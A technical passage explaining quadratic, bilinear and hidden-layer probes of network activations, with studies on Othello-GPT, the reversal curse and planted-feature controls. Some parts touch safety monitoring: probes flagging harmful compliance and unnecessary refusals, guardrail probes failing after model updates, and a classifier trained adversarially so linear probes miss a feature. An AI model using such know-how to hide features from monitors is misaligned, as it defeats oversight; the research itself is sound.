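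One linear probe predicted risk from the prompt's activation with an AUROC of 0.999, and another predicted refusal from the response's activation with an AUROC of 0.992. A third probe predicted mismatches from these two scores. Its AUROC on 600 test examples was 0.906 when linear, 0.976 with CP rank one and 0.974 when fully quadratic. With two inputs, the full quadratic probe has only six parameters, so it does not overfit as it did on agreement.

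The explanation for the linear probe's high score is similar to the one for agreement. Subtracting refusal from risk ranks harmful compliance above all the correct responses and unnecessary refusals below them. If about nine in ten mismatches were harmful compliance, the AUROC would be about 0.9, but the probe would be useless for finding unnecessary refusals because it ranks them last. A single AUROC does not show this, so a monitor for both kinds of mismatch needs a separate score for each.

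### Three probes for a relation between entities

Researchers also use two-token probes for factual relations, such as who someone's mother is. Let s be the activation of the subject (the child) and o the activation of the object (the mother). Three kinds of probe are common.

- A translation probe adds the same vector v to every subject, so that s + v ≈ o.
- A linear-map probe multiplies the subject by a matrix and adds a constant vector, so that Ls + b ≈ o.
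- A bilinear probe scores the pair directly with sᵀMo.

As an example, suppose that Mia is the mother of Ben and Zoe, and Ola is the mother of Kai. Give each of the five people a vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others. For the translation probe, v is the average of o − s over the three facts:

v = (2·Mia + Ola)/3 − (Ben + Zoe + Kai)/3.

For the bilinear probe, M is the sum of one product per fact:

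M = Ben·Miaᵀ + Zoe·Miaᵀ + Kai·Olaᵀ.

The table compares the scores each probe gives the two mothers. For the translation probe, the score is the inner product of s + v with each mother's vector.

| Child | Translation: Mia | Translation: Ola | Bilinear: Mia | Bilinear: Ola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Zoe | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Kai | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The translation probe ranks Mia first as the mother of every child. Its score is (s + v)ᵀo = sᵀo + vᵀo, and here sᵀo is zero for every child and mother, so the ranking doesn't depend on the child. The linear probe on joined activations fails in the same way. Translation works only if the network already represents entities so that the step from subject to object is much the same for every pair.

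The bilinear probe also handles the inverse relation, "child of", without separate training. Since oᵀMᵀs = sᵀMo, the transposed matrix Mᵀ gives Mia a score of 1 with Ben, 1 with Zoe and 0 with Kai.

A linear map can do equally well. With L = Mᵀ and b = 0, the map sends Ben and Zoe to Mia, and Kai to Ola. The map for the inverse relation sends Mia to Ben + Zoe, which matches neither child exactly but has inner product 1 with each of them and 0 with Kai. A linear-map probe that scores candidates by their inner product with its output is a bilinear probe, since (Ls)ᵀo = sᵀLᵀo. If both probes score candidates this way on the same activations, any difference in accuracy comes from how researchers fit the matrix.

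### Family relations and the reversal curse

The reversal curse is the tendency of a language model trained on "A is B" not to infer "B is A". In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half the families, they left out who was whose father or mother, although the models could infer this from facts about sons, daughters, husbands and wives.

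The researchers trained 27 models, using three random seeds for each of nine strengths of weight decay. All learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, they failed on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some still failed and others became almost perfect.

Kim and colleagues then probed a model that had failed (below 40% accuracy on the missing facts) and one that had succeeded (above 98%). They fitted all three probes on 125 families and tested them on 125 others. A probe that used only the family and the relation, and not the subject, would be right a third of the time, because each family has three candidates for each relation.

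In the successful model, the bilinear probe was most accurate in layers 6 to 9 of 12, with a peak above 95%. The translation and linear-map probes stayed near or below one third on average, although the translation probe found some structure for husbands and wives. In the model that failed, all three probes had low accuracy.

The bilinear result is strong evidence that the successful model's activations contain the pairings. None of the test families were in the probe's training data, so it could not have memorized those couples, even though its matrix has 896² = 802,816 coefficients. The names don't reveal the couples either, because one spouse's name can't be predicted from the other's. The activations might contain a tag that both members of a couple share, or each person's activation might contain the other's identity.

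The comparison with the linear map is much weaker evidence, because Kim and colleagues fitted the two probes differently. They fitted the bilinear matrix to true and false pairs by ridge regression and tuned the penalty for each layer and relation. For the linear map, they averaged the model's Jacobian over ten examples and then tuned the overall scale of the result. The Jacobian measures how a small change in the subject's activation changes a later activation. The two probes also have different targets. The linear map predicts the final-layer activation just before the model names the object, while the bilinear probe uses the object's own activation at the same layer as the subject's.

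*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the Jacobian method can underestimate what a linear map can do. The researchers asked models a question about a sentence, such as whether it was in the past, present or future tense. They then trained a linear probe on the activation for the sentence alone to reproduce the model's probabilities for each answer. They report that this probe found linear relations that the Jacobian method missed.

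The mismatch between the model's probabilities and the probe's was measured with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For tense, it was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on a yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.02 roughly corresponds to the probe giving it 83%, and 0.23 to the probe giving it 60%. Truthfulness was also largely linear, while results for the language of a sentence and its subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model.

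Valer and colleagues' probe predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Llama often gave the wrong answer about whether a statement was subjective, but a linear probe on its middle layers could approximately recover those answers. The experiment also shows that a two-token probe is unnecessary when the question is fixed and has only a few possible answers, because an ordinary linear probe with one score per answer can represent the relation. A bilinear probe is useful when the possible answers vary from text to text.

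### Tests of inversion and composition

Kim and colleagues also tested whether their matrices follow the algebra of family relations. Transposing the matrix for "husband" should give a probe for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should give one for "father". In the successful model, both tests worked best in layers 6 to 9, where the original probes were also most accurate.

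The transpose test adds little. Because sᵀMᵀo = oᵀMs, it checks only whether the "husband" probe can pick the right wife for a given husband as well as the right husband for a given wife. A probe that scores true pairs near 1 and all other pairs near 0 passes automatically.

The product test is harder to pass. In sᵀM_mother M_husband o, the first matrix has to lead from the child to the mother in a form that the second can use. This works for perpendicular vectors of length one, as in the example with Mia and Ola, but not in general. If an invertible matrix G changes the activations from h to Gh, then M becomes (G⁻¹)ᵀMG⁻¹, and the product of two such matrices usually represents a different relation unless G is a rotation or reflection. Passing the test is therefore evidence about the arrangement of the activations, while failing it could merely reflect the choice of coordinates. (The paper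 prints the two matrices in the opposite order, which under its own scoring formula would describe a mother-in-law.)

In a final experiment, Kim and colleagues changed one fact in a model, such as the name of someone's husband, and checked whether related facts changed too. Across models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe correlated strongly with how well these edits spread (R² = 0.939). The models fall largely into two groups, those that escape the reversal curse and those that do not, so two clusters of points could account for much of this correlation. Edits spread best when the researchers changed layers 1 to 4, which come before the layers where the bilinear probe works best. The researchers suggest that the structure forms in the earlier layers and that attention heads carry out the bilinear comparison. They propose testing the role of attention heads by intervening on those whose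 behaviour resembles the fitted matrices.

### Analogies as translations

Some relations do appear to be translations. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on two groups of entities with the same pattern of relations. Each entity had one counterpart in the other group, which the model had to predict when given the entity and a special token f. Some entities were never paired with their counterparts in training, so the model had to infer them.

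As the model learned to do this, the offset from an entity's vector to its counterpart's output vector became closer to parallel with the vector for f. The token f also attended more strongly to the entity. The researchers conclude that the model retrieves the entity and adds f to it, which is the assumption behind a translation probe. One-to-one counterparts in matching groups are the ideal case for translation. A relation such as "mother of" is harder to represent this way because siblings share a mother, so translation would place them all at the same point.

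Minegishi and colleagues gave a similar puzzle in the prompt to Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The sum of squared distances between counterparts' activations fell in the later layers as the probability of the correct answer rose. This is indirect evidence for translation, because if every counterpart differed by exactly f, the sum would be the number of pairs times ‖f‖², which could be large. The sum also falls if all the activations shrink. The researchers acknowledge that much of their evidence about the mechanism is correlational.

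### Relations between word meanings

Bilinear probes have been much less successful on relations between ordinary nouns. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six such relations. Hypernymy links a word to a more general one, such as "robin" to "bird", and hyponymy is the reverse. Holonymy and meronymy link wholes and parts, and the other two are synonymy and antonymy. Its probe has one matrix for each relation and a seventh for unrelated words, and a softmax turns the seven bilinear scores into probabilities.

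Cao and colleagues chose this form because, for a given word, each matrix defines a hyperplane in the space of the other word's activations. High accuracy would mean, for example, that a word's hypernyms lie in a separate region of that space. They argue that joining the two activations would create a space of word pairs, which is no longer the model's own.

They also guarded against shortcuts. No word, in any of its forms, appeared in both the training and the test pairs. They cite an earlier study of hypernymy in which a probe with one hidden layer scored above 90% when it had seen one of the two words in training, but below 60% when it had seen neither. They excluded pairs from the same sentence, and they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, which can learn only how common each relation is.

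The table gives the F1 that remains after this subtraction. FastText assigns each word the same vector regardless of context. ModernBERT is a masked language model, LLaDA is a diffusion language model, and Llama is a left-to-right language model. The second column counts distinct pairs of word senses.

| Relation | Sense pairs | fastText | ModernBERT-large | LLaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
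| Hypernymy | 3,571 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | 3,573 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonymy | 353 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronymy | 354 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | 1,637 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 137 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the models represent asymmetric relations, such as hypernymy, more clearly than symmetric ones. They see the poor results for synonymy as possible evidence that a model cannot learn word meaning purely from the contexts in which words occur.

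Another possible explanation is the size of the probe. With activations of length 4,096, seven full matrices have about 117 million coefficients. The researchers had about 2.2 million pairs of related tokens, but these came from only about 9,600 pairs of senses, with just 137 for antonymy. In Lee and Kondor's experiment, a quadratic probe with far fewer coefficients per example overfitted badly. Limiting each matrix to rank 50 would reduce the total to about 2.9 million coefficients. The comparison between models is also uneven, because a probe on fastText's vectors of length 300 has only 630,000 coefficients. This may contribute to fastText's lead on antonymy, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the importance of word identity for that relation.

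They also measured directionality by swapping the two words. If the probe predicts hypernymy for "robin" and "bird", it should predict hyponymy for "bird" and "robin", while a prediction of synonymy should stay the same. The score counts only pairs for which both predictions are correct. With the random baseline subtracted, the score was at most 0.18 for any relation and model.

This low score reflects the probe as well as the activations. The researchers trained separate matrices for hypernymy and hyponymy, and they removed reversed pairs from the data so that the probe could not learn from examples how the two relations are connected. If they had instead made one matrix the transpose of the other, done the same for wholes and parts, and made the remaining matrices symmetric, swapping the words would always have changed the predicted relation to its inverse, and every correct prediction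 would have counted towards directionality.

Hypernymy is also transitive. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal. Cao and colleagues trained the probe only on direct links and tested it on chains of two to nine. For Llama, the score for hypernymy or hyponymy stayed above 0.10 for up to six links and fell below zero for nine. The form of a bilinear probe does not make the relation it scores transitive. If M represents one link, the natural probe for two links is the product MM, which can give quite different scores from M. The decline therefore does not show that the models fail to represent the longer chains.

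### Binding names to attributes

Bilinear probes can also link tokens that single-token probes have identified. In the text "Ana is a pilot and Ben is a chef", linear probes might identify the two names and two jobs, but not who has which job. If the network adds one tag to the activations of "Ana" and "pilot" and a different tag to those of "Ben" and "chef", a bilinear probe can match each name to its job. It needs only a low-rank W that compares activations along the tag directions. W can be symmetric because the single-token probes have already identified which token is the name and which is the job.

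Feng, Russell and Steinhardt call a space of this kind a binding subspace. Their propositional probes use it to combine information decoded from separate tokens into statements that link an entity to an attribute.

### From the probe's score to the network

A bilinear probe's success reveals more about a network when simpler properties of the two tokens can't explain it. In the agreement experiment they can, because linear probes read the grammatical number of each word and the bilinear step only multiplies the two. In the family experiment, properties such as surname, sex and generation would not identify a person's husband among three candidates, so the network must have stored something specific to the couple. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers could swap the matching components of two people's activations and check whether it then names the other person's husband.

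When a bilinear probe fails, researchers can first train it on increasing amounts of data. If its test score is still rising at the largest size, a lack of data is limiting it. They can also lower the rank of W. If the smaller probe does better, as CP rank one did on agreement, the larger one missed information it could have extracted.

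## Probes with one hidden layer

Quadratic and bilinear probes combine features in a fixed way, by multiplying them. A probe with one hidden layer learns its own nonlinear features from the training data, so it can solve many more tasks. However, its success reveals less about how the activations encode the answer.

### From activation to score

For a yes-or-no property, a probe with ℓ hidden units computes

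s = v₁g(u₁ᵀh + e₁) + … + v_ℓ g(u_ℓᵀh + e_ℓ) + c,

where g is usually ReLU. Each unit computes a linear score of its own, and the probe adds up the positive ones with weights v₁ to v_ℓ.

For several classes, the output weights form a matrix with one row per class. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, write the probe as softmax(W₂g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) and use 50 hidden units. They chose one hidden layer as a compromise, because linear probes memorize less but some linguistic features may not be linearly separable. Some papers call this a two-layer network because they count the weight matrices.

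A hidden unit's output is zero on one side of a hyperplane and grows linearly on the other. The probe's score is linear wherever no unit switches on or off, and it bends where one does. With a single unit, the score only rises or only falls along u₁, so the boundary is still a hyperplane and the probe has no advantage over a linear one.

Two units are enough for the equality task, in which a and b are each +1 or −1.

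| a | b | g(a + b) | g(−a − b) | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Like the quadratic probe, this probe computes a + b as a single linear score of the activation. One hidden unit uses this score and the other uses its negative. Together they output |a + b|, whereas the quadratic probe used (a + b)². Both probes measure how far the activation lies from the central plane where a + b = 0, regardless of side.

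A hidden-layer probe with at least two units can also reproduce any linear probe's score t exactly, because t = g(t) − g(−t).

### What extra units add

Each extra unit adds at most one bend along any straight line through activation space. With enough bends, the "yes" region can split into separate pieces. Suppose we want to know whether an odd number of three statements are true, where each statement counts +1 if true and −1 if false. If t is the sum of the three values, the score

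g(t + 3) − 2g(t + 1) + 2g(t − 1) − 1

is +1 for three true statements, −1 for two, +1 for one and −1 for none. This takes only one more unit than the equality task, while a polynomial needs degree three. The probe's form does not change, so its success gives no direct indication of how many features interact.

The number of regions can grow very quickly with width. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 64 hyperplanes can create 2⁶⁴ regions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, one for each combination of active and inactive units. The probe has only 262,273 parameters, so its scores in these regions cannot all be set independently. But as the width grows without limit, these probes can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as we like, and Lee and Kondor object to this freedom.

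Polynomials of unlimited degree can approximate the same functions as ReLU layers of unlimited width. A squared projection λ(uᵀh)², as in Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe, is itself a hidden unit that squares its input instead of applying ReLU. Using more than d of these units adds nothing, since d eigenvectors are enough for any quadratic form, so going further requires a higher degree. ReLU units have no such limit, and each one adds 4,098 parameters at d = 4096. Going from a full quadratic polynomial to a full cubic one adds about 11.5 billion coefficients, although low-rank terms avoid most of them.

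Quadratic probes and one-hidden-layer ReLU probes also behave differently far from the training data. Eight ReLU units can match t² to within about 0.006 for t between −1 and 1. Beyond that range, the ReLU score continues in a straight line, so at t = 3 it is about 4.5, while t² is 9. Two probes that give nearly the same scores on ordinary activations can therefore give very different scores on an unusual one.

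### Random starts and unreadable weights

Training a hidden-layer probe is a non-convex problem, so the result can depend on the random initial weights. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training example receives no gradient, and since the activations are frozen, its output on those examples stays at zero. If this happens to one of the two units in the equality task, the probe can get at most three of the four cases right, whereas with better initial weights it gets all four.

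Wider probes and larger datasets reduce this risk. In the Othello study described below, researchers trained each probe 100 times, and the standard deviation of the error rate was at most 0.10 percentage points for the hidden-layer probes, about the same as for the linear ones. But Lee and Kondor's small perceptron was the least stable of the probes they retrained after changes of coordinates. Researchers therefore need to train a hidden-layer probe several times and report the spread.

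Repeated training does not make the weights easier to interpret. The scores 1 − |a − b| and |a + b| − 1 solve the equality task equally well, although the first uses the difference between the features and the second uses their sum. Neither contains the product ab. Unlike a full quadratic probe, a ReLU probe has no coefficients for products of coordinates, because its score is linear within each region. The interaction comes from changes in which units are active, and in a probe with hundreds of units it may be spread over all of them.

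### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

The best-known success of a one-hidden-layer probe involves Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move sequences of 20 million randomly played games. The model received no information about the board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

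The researchers then trained probes to label each square "black", "white" or "empty" from the activation after a given move. Linear probes had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1%, depending on the layer. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". "Mine" is black on odd turns and white on even turns. With these labels, a linear probe's error rate fell to 0.4%. The table converts the paper's accuracies into error rates.

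| Study | Network | Labels for discs | Probe | Lowest error at any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Untrained | Black, white | Linear | 26.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Untrained | Black, white | One hidden layer | 25.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Trained | Black, white | Linear | 20.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Trained | Black, white | One hidden layer | 1.7 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Trained | Black, white | Linear | 25.0 |
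| Nanda and colleagues | Trained | Black, white | One hidden layer | 1.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Trained | Mine, yours | Linear | 0.4 |

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one shows that the hidden-layer probe did not compute the board by itself. At layer 7, the hidden layer reduced the error by 20.5 points on the trained network but by only 2.5 on the untrained one. Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline is less useful because its accuracy, 34% to 37%, is below the roughly 53% that a probe would get by always predicting "empty". Something probably went wrong in training that baseline's probe.

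The relabelling works because a disc's colour depends on whether two binary variables match. A disc is black exactly when it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. Let m be +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for an empty square, and let τ be +1 on odd turns and −1 on even ones. If the activation contains m and τ along separate directions, two ReLU units can compute |m + τ|, which is 2 for a black disc, 1 for an empty square and 0 for a white disc. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of hidden units, so real activations are evidently more complicated than this, or the extra units help training.

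The same account explains the linear probe's error rate. About 47% of the squares in the data hold a disc. A probe that recognized every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is within the 20% to 25% range the two studies report.

The gap between the linear and hidden-layer probes therefore came from the choice of labels. Li and colleagues were right that a linear probe cannot read colour well from these activations, and Nanda and colleagues do not dispute it. But that result did not show that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear. Training one linear probe on the odd turns and another on the even turns could have exposed the problem, and researchers can use this simple test when they suspect that a second feature, such as the turn, reverses a label. Within each group, "black" and "mine" always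 agree or always disagree, so both probes should succeed.

Both teams also tested whether the network uses the board representation. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to change an activation until their hidden-layer probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that could never arise in legal play, it was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors by adding the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer.

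These interventions show that the network uses information about the board, but the nonlinear edits did not settle how the network encodes it. The vector addition is stronger evidence for a linear encoding because it moves the activations along one fixed direction per square and label. It also made fewer errors when erasing discs, 0.02 compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The rules are the same for both players, so a network predicting legal moves benefits from representing each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, even though black and white seem natural to someone looking at a board. They give the example of a neuron that stores the square of a distance. A researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's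 law of gravity.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended this work in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello. They conclude that all seven learned the board layout and that the models' board features were very similar.

### A feature that linear probes miss

By contrast, a puzzle from BlueDot, an organization that teaches AI safety, involves a real nonlinear encoding. It provides a small text classifier that detects eight features, such as whether a text contains a question, mentions food or names a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. Solvers have to find which feature linear probes cannot read from a 64-dimensional hidden layer and work out how the network stores it.

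One solver trained a logistic regression and a small one-hidden-layer probe for each feature. For seven features, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487, about chance, while the hidden-layer probe scored 0.987. The comparison identified "country" as the feature but didn't show how it was encoded, so the solver tried a series of simpler explanations.

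| Attempt to detect "country" | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine two of the other seven labels with "and", "or" or "exactly one" | At most 51.2% agreement in 63 tests |
| Choose the class with the nearer average activation | 49.5% accuracy |
| Use the length of the activation, with shorter meaning "country" | AUROC 0.79 |
| Fit a quadratic probe to the eight main principal components | AUROC 0.973 |
| Use only the quadratic probe's dominant eigenvector | AUROC 0.944 |
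| Square the projection onto the linear probe's "food" direction | AUROC 0.976 |

The first test ruled out a repeat of the equality task with two labelled features. The activation's length then suggested that distance from a centre mattered, but only in some directions. The quadratic probe identified the main direction. Its largest eigenvalue by magnitude was negative and more than three times the size of the next, so the score for "country" fell as activations moved away from the centre either way along the corresponding eigenvector. That eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction for "food".

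The network therefore stores two features along nearly the same line. The sign of the projection shows whether the text mentions food, and a small projection of either sign shows that it names a country. The four kinds of text fall along the line in the order "neither", "country only", "both" and "food only". A linear probe can separate "food only" from the rest, but it cannot separate the two middle groups from the two outer ones. All four groups were about equally common in the data, so the network was not exploiting a correlation between food and countries.

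In this case, "country" is a reasonable label to probe for, because the network's task is to output it. The network's later layers also contain ReLU units, which can respond to the size of a projection just as a hidden-layer probe can.

The solver then trained another version of the classifier against a linear adversary, a second classifier trained to predict "country" from the hidden layer while the network learned to prevent it. A linear probe then had an AUROC of 0.519, and a probe with one hidden layer had 0.974. Texts that name a country formed two clusters with the other texts between them. Training can therefore make a feature nearly undetectable by linear probes without removing it. The network was very small, so this result isn't evidence that language models commonly store features this way.

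### Checking whether a result depends on linear probes

Researchers also use hidden-layer probes to check conclusions they reached with linear ones. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, compares two world models (networks that predict how an environment will change) on a simulated running robot. The two models use different internal representations, so Vakalis trains probes to read the same observable quantities from both, then measures how far each model's five-step predictions are from what actually happens.

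Vakalis compared the probe errors of two models in a single environment and does not generalize from the result. With linear probes, the errors were 0.384 and 0.840, a ratio of 0.457. With a hidden layer of 64 units, the errors rose to 0.494 and 0.997, a ratio of 0.495, and the two models' confidence intervals still did not overlap. The ranking was therefore not an artefact of using linear probes, although the size of the errors did depend on the probe.

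Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, then replace the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests with the linear probe and in seven of nine with a one-hidden-layer probe at the same layers.

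Updating the model changed the hidden-layer probe's AUROC by at most 0.0079 in these tests. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but its threshold no longer worked. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between half and twice its target in all nine tests.

A conclusion can also hold when the richer probe is clearly more accurate. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) compares brain activity with an image classifier by mapping both to a shared set of features. Adding a hidden layer of 128 units to the maps raised the correlation between predicted and actual features by 0.12 to 0.14 but did not change the order of the main results. The check covered one person and one network, and the paper presents it as a sanity check, not as evidence that nonlinearity is irrelevant.

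*GENEB* (2026) uses a probe with 256 hidden units to check a ranking of models trained on genetic sequences. Across 11 models and 13 tasks, the hidden layer raised the average Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) by only 0.011. The paper also examines how well the rankings with and without the hidden layer agree, which is more relevant evidence because larger gains and losses could cancel out in the average.

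Such checks test only whether the conclusion depends on the probe's form. The two probes usually use the same labels, training data and layer, so a mistake in any of these can affect both. In the Othello study, switching to a hidden-layer probe changed the answer, but researchers had to change the labels to explain why.

### Interpreting success and failure

If a one-hidden-layer probe succeeds on new examples, a single layer of simple nonlinear units is enough to compute the answer from the activation. Later layers of the network often contain units of the same kind, so they could in principle compute it too. The probe's accuracy does not establish that they do, or which features the probe combined. Li and colleagues' untrained network supplied part of the missing evidence by showing that training had put the information in the activations. The puzzle solver's sequence of simpler probes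 supplied another part by replacing an opaque probe with one squared projection.

When a probe with one hidden layer fails, the result is hard to interpret because training may have missed weights that would have worked. *Refit the Probe* describes models in which a linear probe read a target poorly, scoring 0.560 at one layer and 0.572 at the next. A hidden-layer probe scored lower, at 0.525 and 0.517. Since a hidden-layer probe can reproduce any linear probe, its lower scores must come from training or overfitting. They give no evidence of extra nonlinear information, but they don't rule it out.

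A probe with one hidden layer can represent some functions that are hard to learn through training. For example, the score for three statements can be extended to tell whether an odd number of ten features are present, using only ten ReLU units. But if the features are independent and each is present half the time, knowing nine or fewer of them doesn't help predict the answer, so training has no partial solution to build on. A researcher who suspects such a combination does better to test it on linear scores for the ten features, as Lee and Kondor did with their three statements.

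## What a gain over a linear probe shows

When a richer probe beats a linear one, it is tempting to conclude that the network represents the property nonlinearly and uses it in that form. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The richer probe scores higher on new examples.
2. The difference did not come from the probe, its training or the choice of labels.
3. The activations therefore hold the property in a form that the richer probe can read and a linear one cannot.
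4. The network may therefore use the property in that form.

A gain over a linear probe may be due to chance. Both probes are tested on the same examples, so the difference in accuracy depends only on the examples that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose that, out of 2,000 examples, the richer probe alone is right on 160 and the linear probe alone on 140. The richer probe leads by 20 examples, or one percentage point. If the two were equally good, the difference would have a standard deviation of √300, or about 17 examples, so this lead is weak evidence that the richer probe is better.

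### Memorization and tasks the probe can solve itself

Training a probe on random labels measures how much it can learn when there is nothing to find. *Refit the Probe* gives each sequence the labels of another sequence and trains a control probe with the same capacity and training budget as the real one. This swap preserves any pattern that depends only on position, so the control also measures how well the probe could do from position alone. On the parity task, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

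If inputs repeat, a control with random labels must give each input the same label every time it appears. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests whether a small nonlinear network can read a task's answer from activations at layers where adding a vector makes the model perform the task. Its control gives each input the same random label across eight prompt templates. This control showed that six apparent successes were shortcuts through the labels.

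Li and Subramani compare probes by subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the nonlinear probe's. They take a negative difference to mean that the extra capacity captured spurious correlations. But if a hidden layer adds 4 points on the real task and 10 on the control task, the difference is −6, and the 4 points may still be genuine. Testing both probes on words absent from training is a more direct check, because a probe cannot have memorized the labels of those words.

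Researchers can check whether the probe solved the real task by itself, which random labels do not reveal, by training the same probe on an untrained network, as in the Othello study, or on the raw input. For example, *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (2026) tests whether frozen representations of chemical compounds predict which compounds are active but not toxic. On one dataset, replacing a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron raised the AUROC of the CLOOME representation from 0.549 to 0.607. The same perceptron trained from scratch on the compounds' chemical fingerprints reached 0.606, so the nonlinear probe's gain is no evidence that CLOOME had organized the information usefully.

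A probe can also succeed by using surface features that happen to correlate with the label. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, by comparing two sets of questions that may differ in style. It therefore requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from the surface differences between the sets, as well as a comparison with random labels.

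### Unequal training

A fair comparison gives both probes the same examples, loss and number of tuning attempts. Tuning should also include weak weight penalties, because a linear solution may need large weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small network in which linear readouts can recover both a feature v₁ and the "exactly one" combination of v₁ and v₂. If we treat the total output of each group of neurons as one input, the squared weights sum to about 46 for v₁ and 267 for the combination, so a weight-decay penalty would be almost six times larger for the combination. A heavily penalized linear probe could miss it, and a richer probe's gain would then look like evidence of nonlinear encoding.

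Learning curves can also help show whether the linear probe scores lower because it had too little training data. If it is still improving at the largest training size while the richer probe has levelled off, more data might close the gap. If both have levelled off at different scores, sample size is a less likely explanation.

Differences in the training objective are harder to spot, because two probes may have the same loss function but penalize errors differently, as the linear and RBF structural probes do. One check is to train a linear probe to reproduce the richer probe's scores instead of the original labels. If it matches the richer probe's accuracy on new examples, a linear solution existed and ordinary training missed it. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because this training may also have missed a linear solution.

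### An awkward choice of labels

A gain can also arise because the label combines features that the network stores separately, as the labels "black" and "white" did in Othello. Splitting the data by one of those features also works for other labels, such as subject-verb agreement. Researchers would train one linear probe on sentences with singular subjects and another on sentences with plural subjects. When the subject is plural, "the two agree" means the same as "the verb is plural", which a linear probe may read easily.

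If the linear probes succeed on both parts, the third step needs careful wording, because the nonlinearity may lie only in the label's definition.

### Planted features as a control

When a richer probe shows no gain, the structure may be absent or the probe may have failed to find it. Planted features help distinguish these cases. Lee and Kondor tested their probes on synthetic activations for which they knew the required polynomial degree. A harder test is to add known features to the real activations, with the original noise and the same number of training examples.

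To plant an equality task, a researcher can replace each activation h with

h′ = h + ε(a·p + b·q),

where p and q are perpendicular vectors of length one, and a and b are chosen at random as +1 or −1 for each example. The label records whether a equals b. A linear probe should stay at chance, and a quadratic probe should succeed if ε is large enough.

The activations' ordinary variation along p and q acts as noise and limits a probe's score. Suppose this noise is Gaussian and independent in the two directions, with standard deviation σ, and that the probe reads only those directions. If ε = σ, the probe can identify each feature 84% of the time. It gets equality right when both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. If ε = 2σ, it can identify each feature 98% of the time and equality 96% of the time. A probe that scores 73% may therefore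 already be as accurate as the noise allows.

The planted features should be about as easy to read as the real ones. For example, if a linear probe reads a subject's number with 90% accuracy, the researcher can adjust ε until a linear probe also reads a and b with 90% accuracy. If the quadratic probe then detects the planted equality but does no better than the linear probe on the real property, the linear probe is probably not missing a product of two features of that strength. If the quadratic probe also misses the planted equality, its failure on the real property is uninformative.

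Planting a feature along a single direction tests whether a richer probe's gain comes from structure that a linear probe misses. The richer probe should gain little on this feature, because a linear probe can already detect it. If it gains as much as it does on the real property, the comparison favours it for some other reason, such as better tuning.

### The information-theoretic objection

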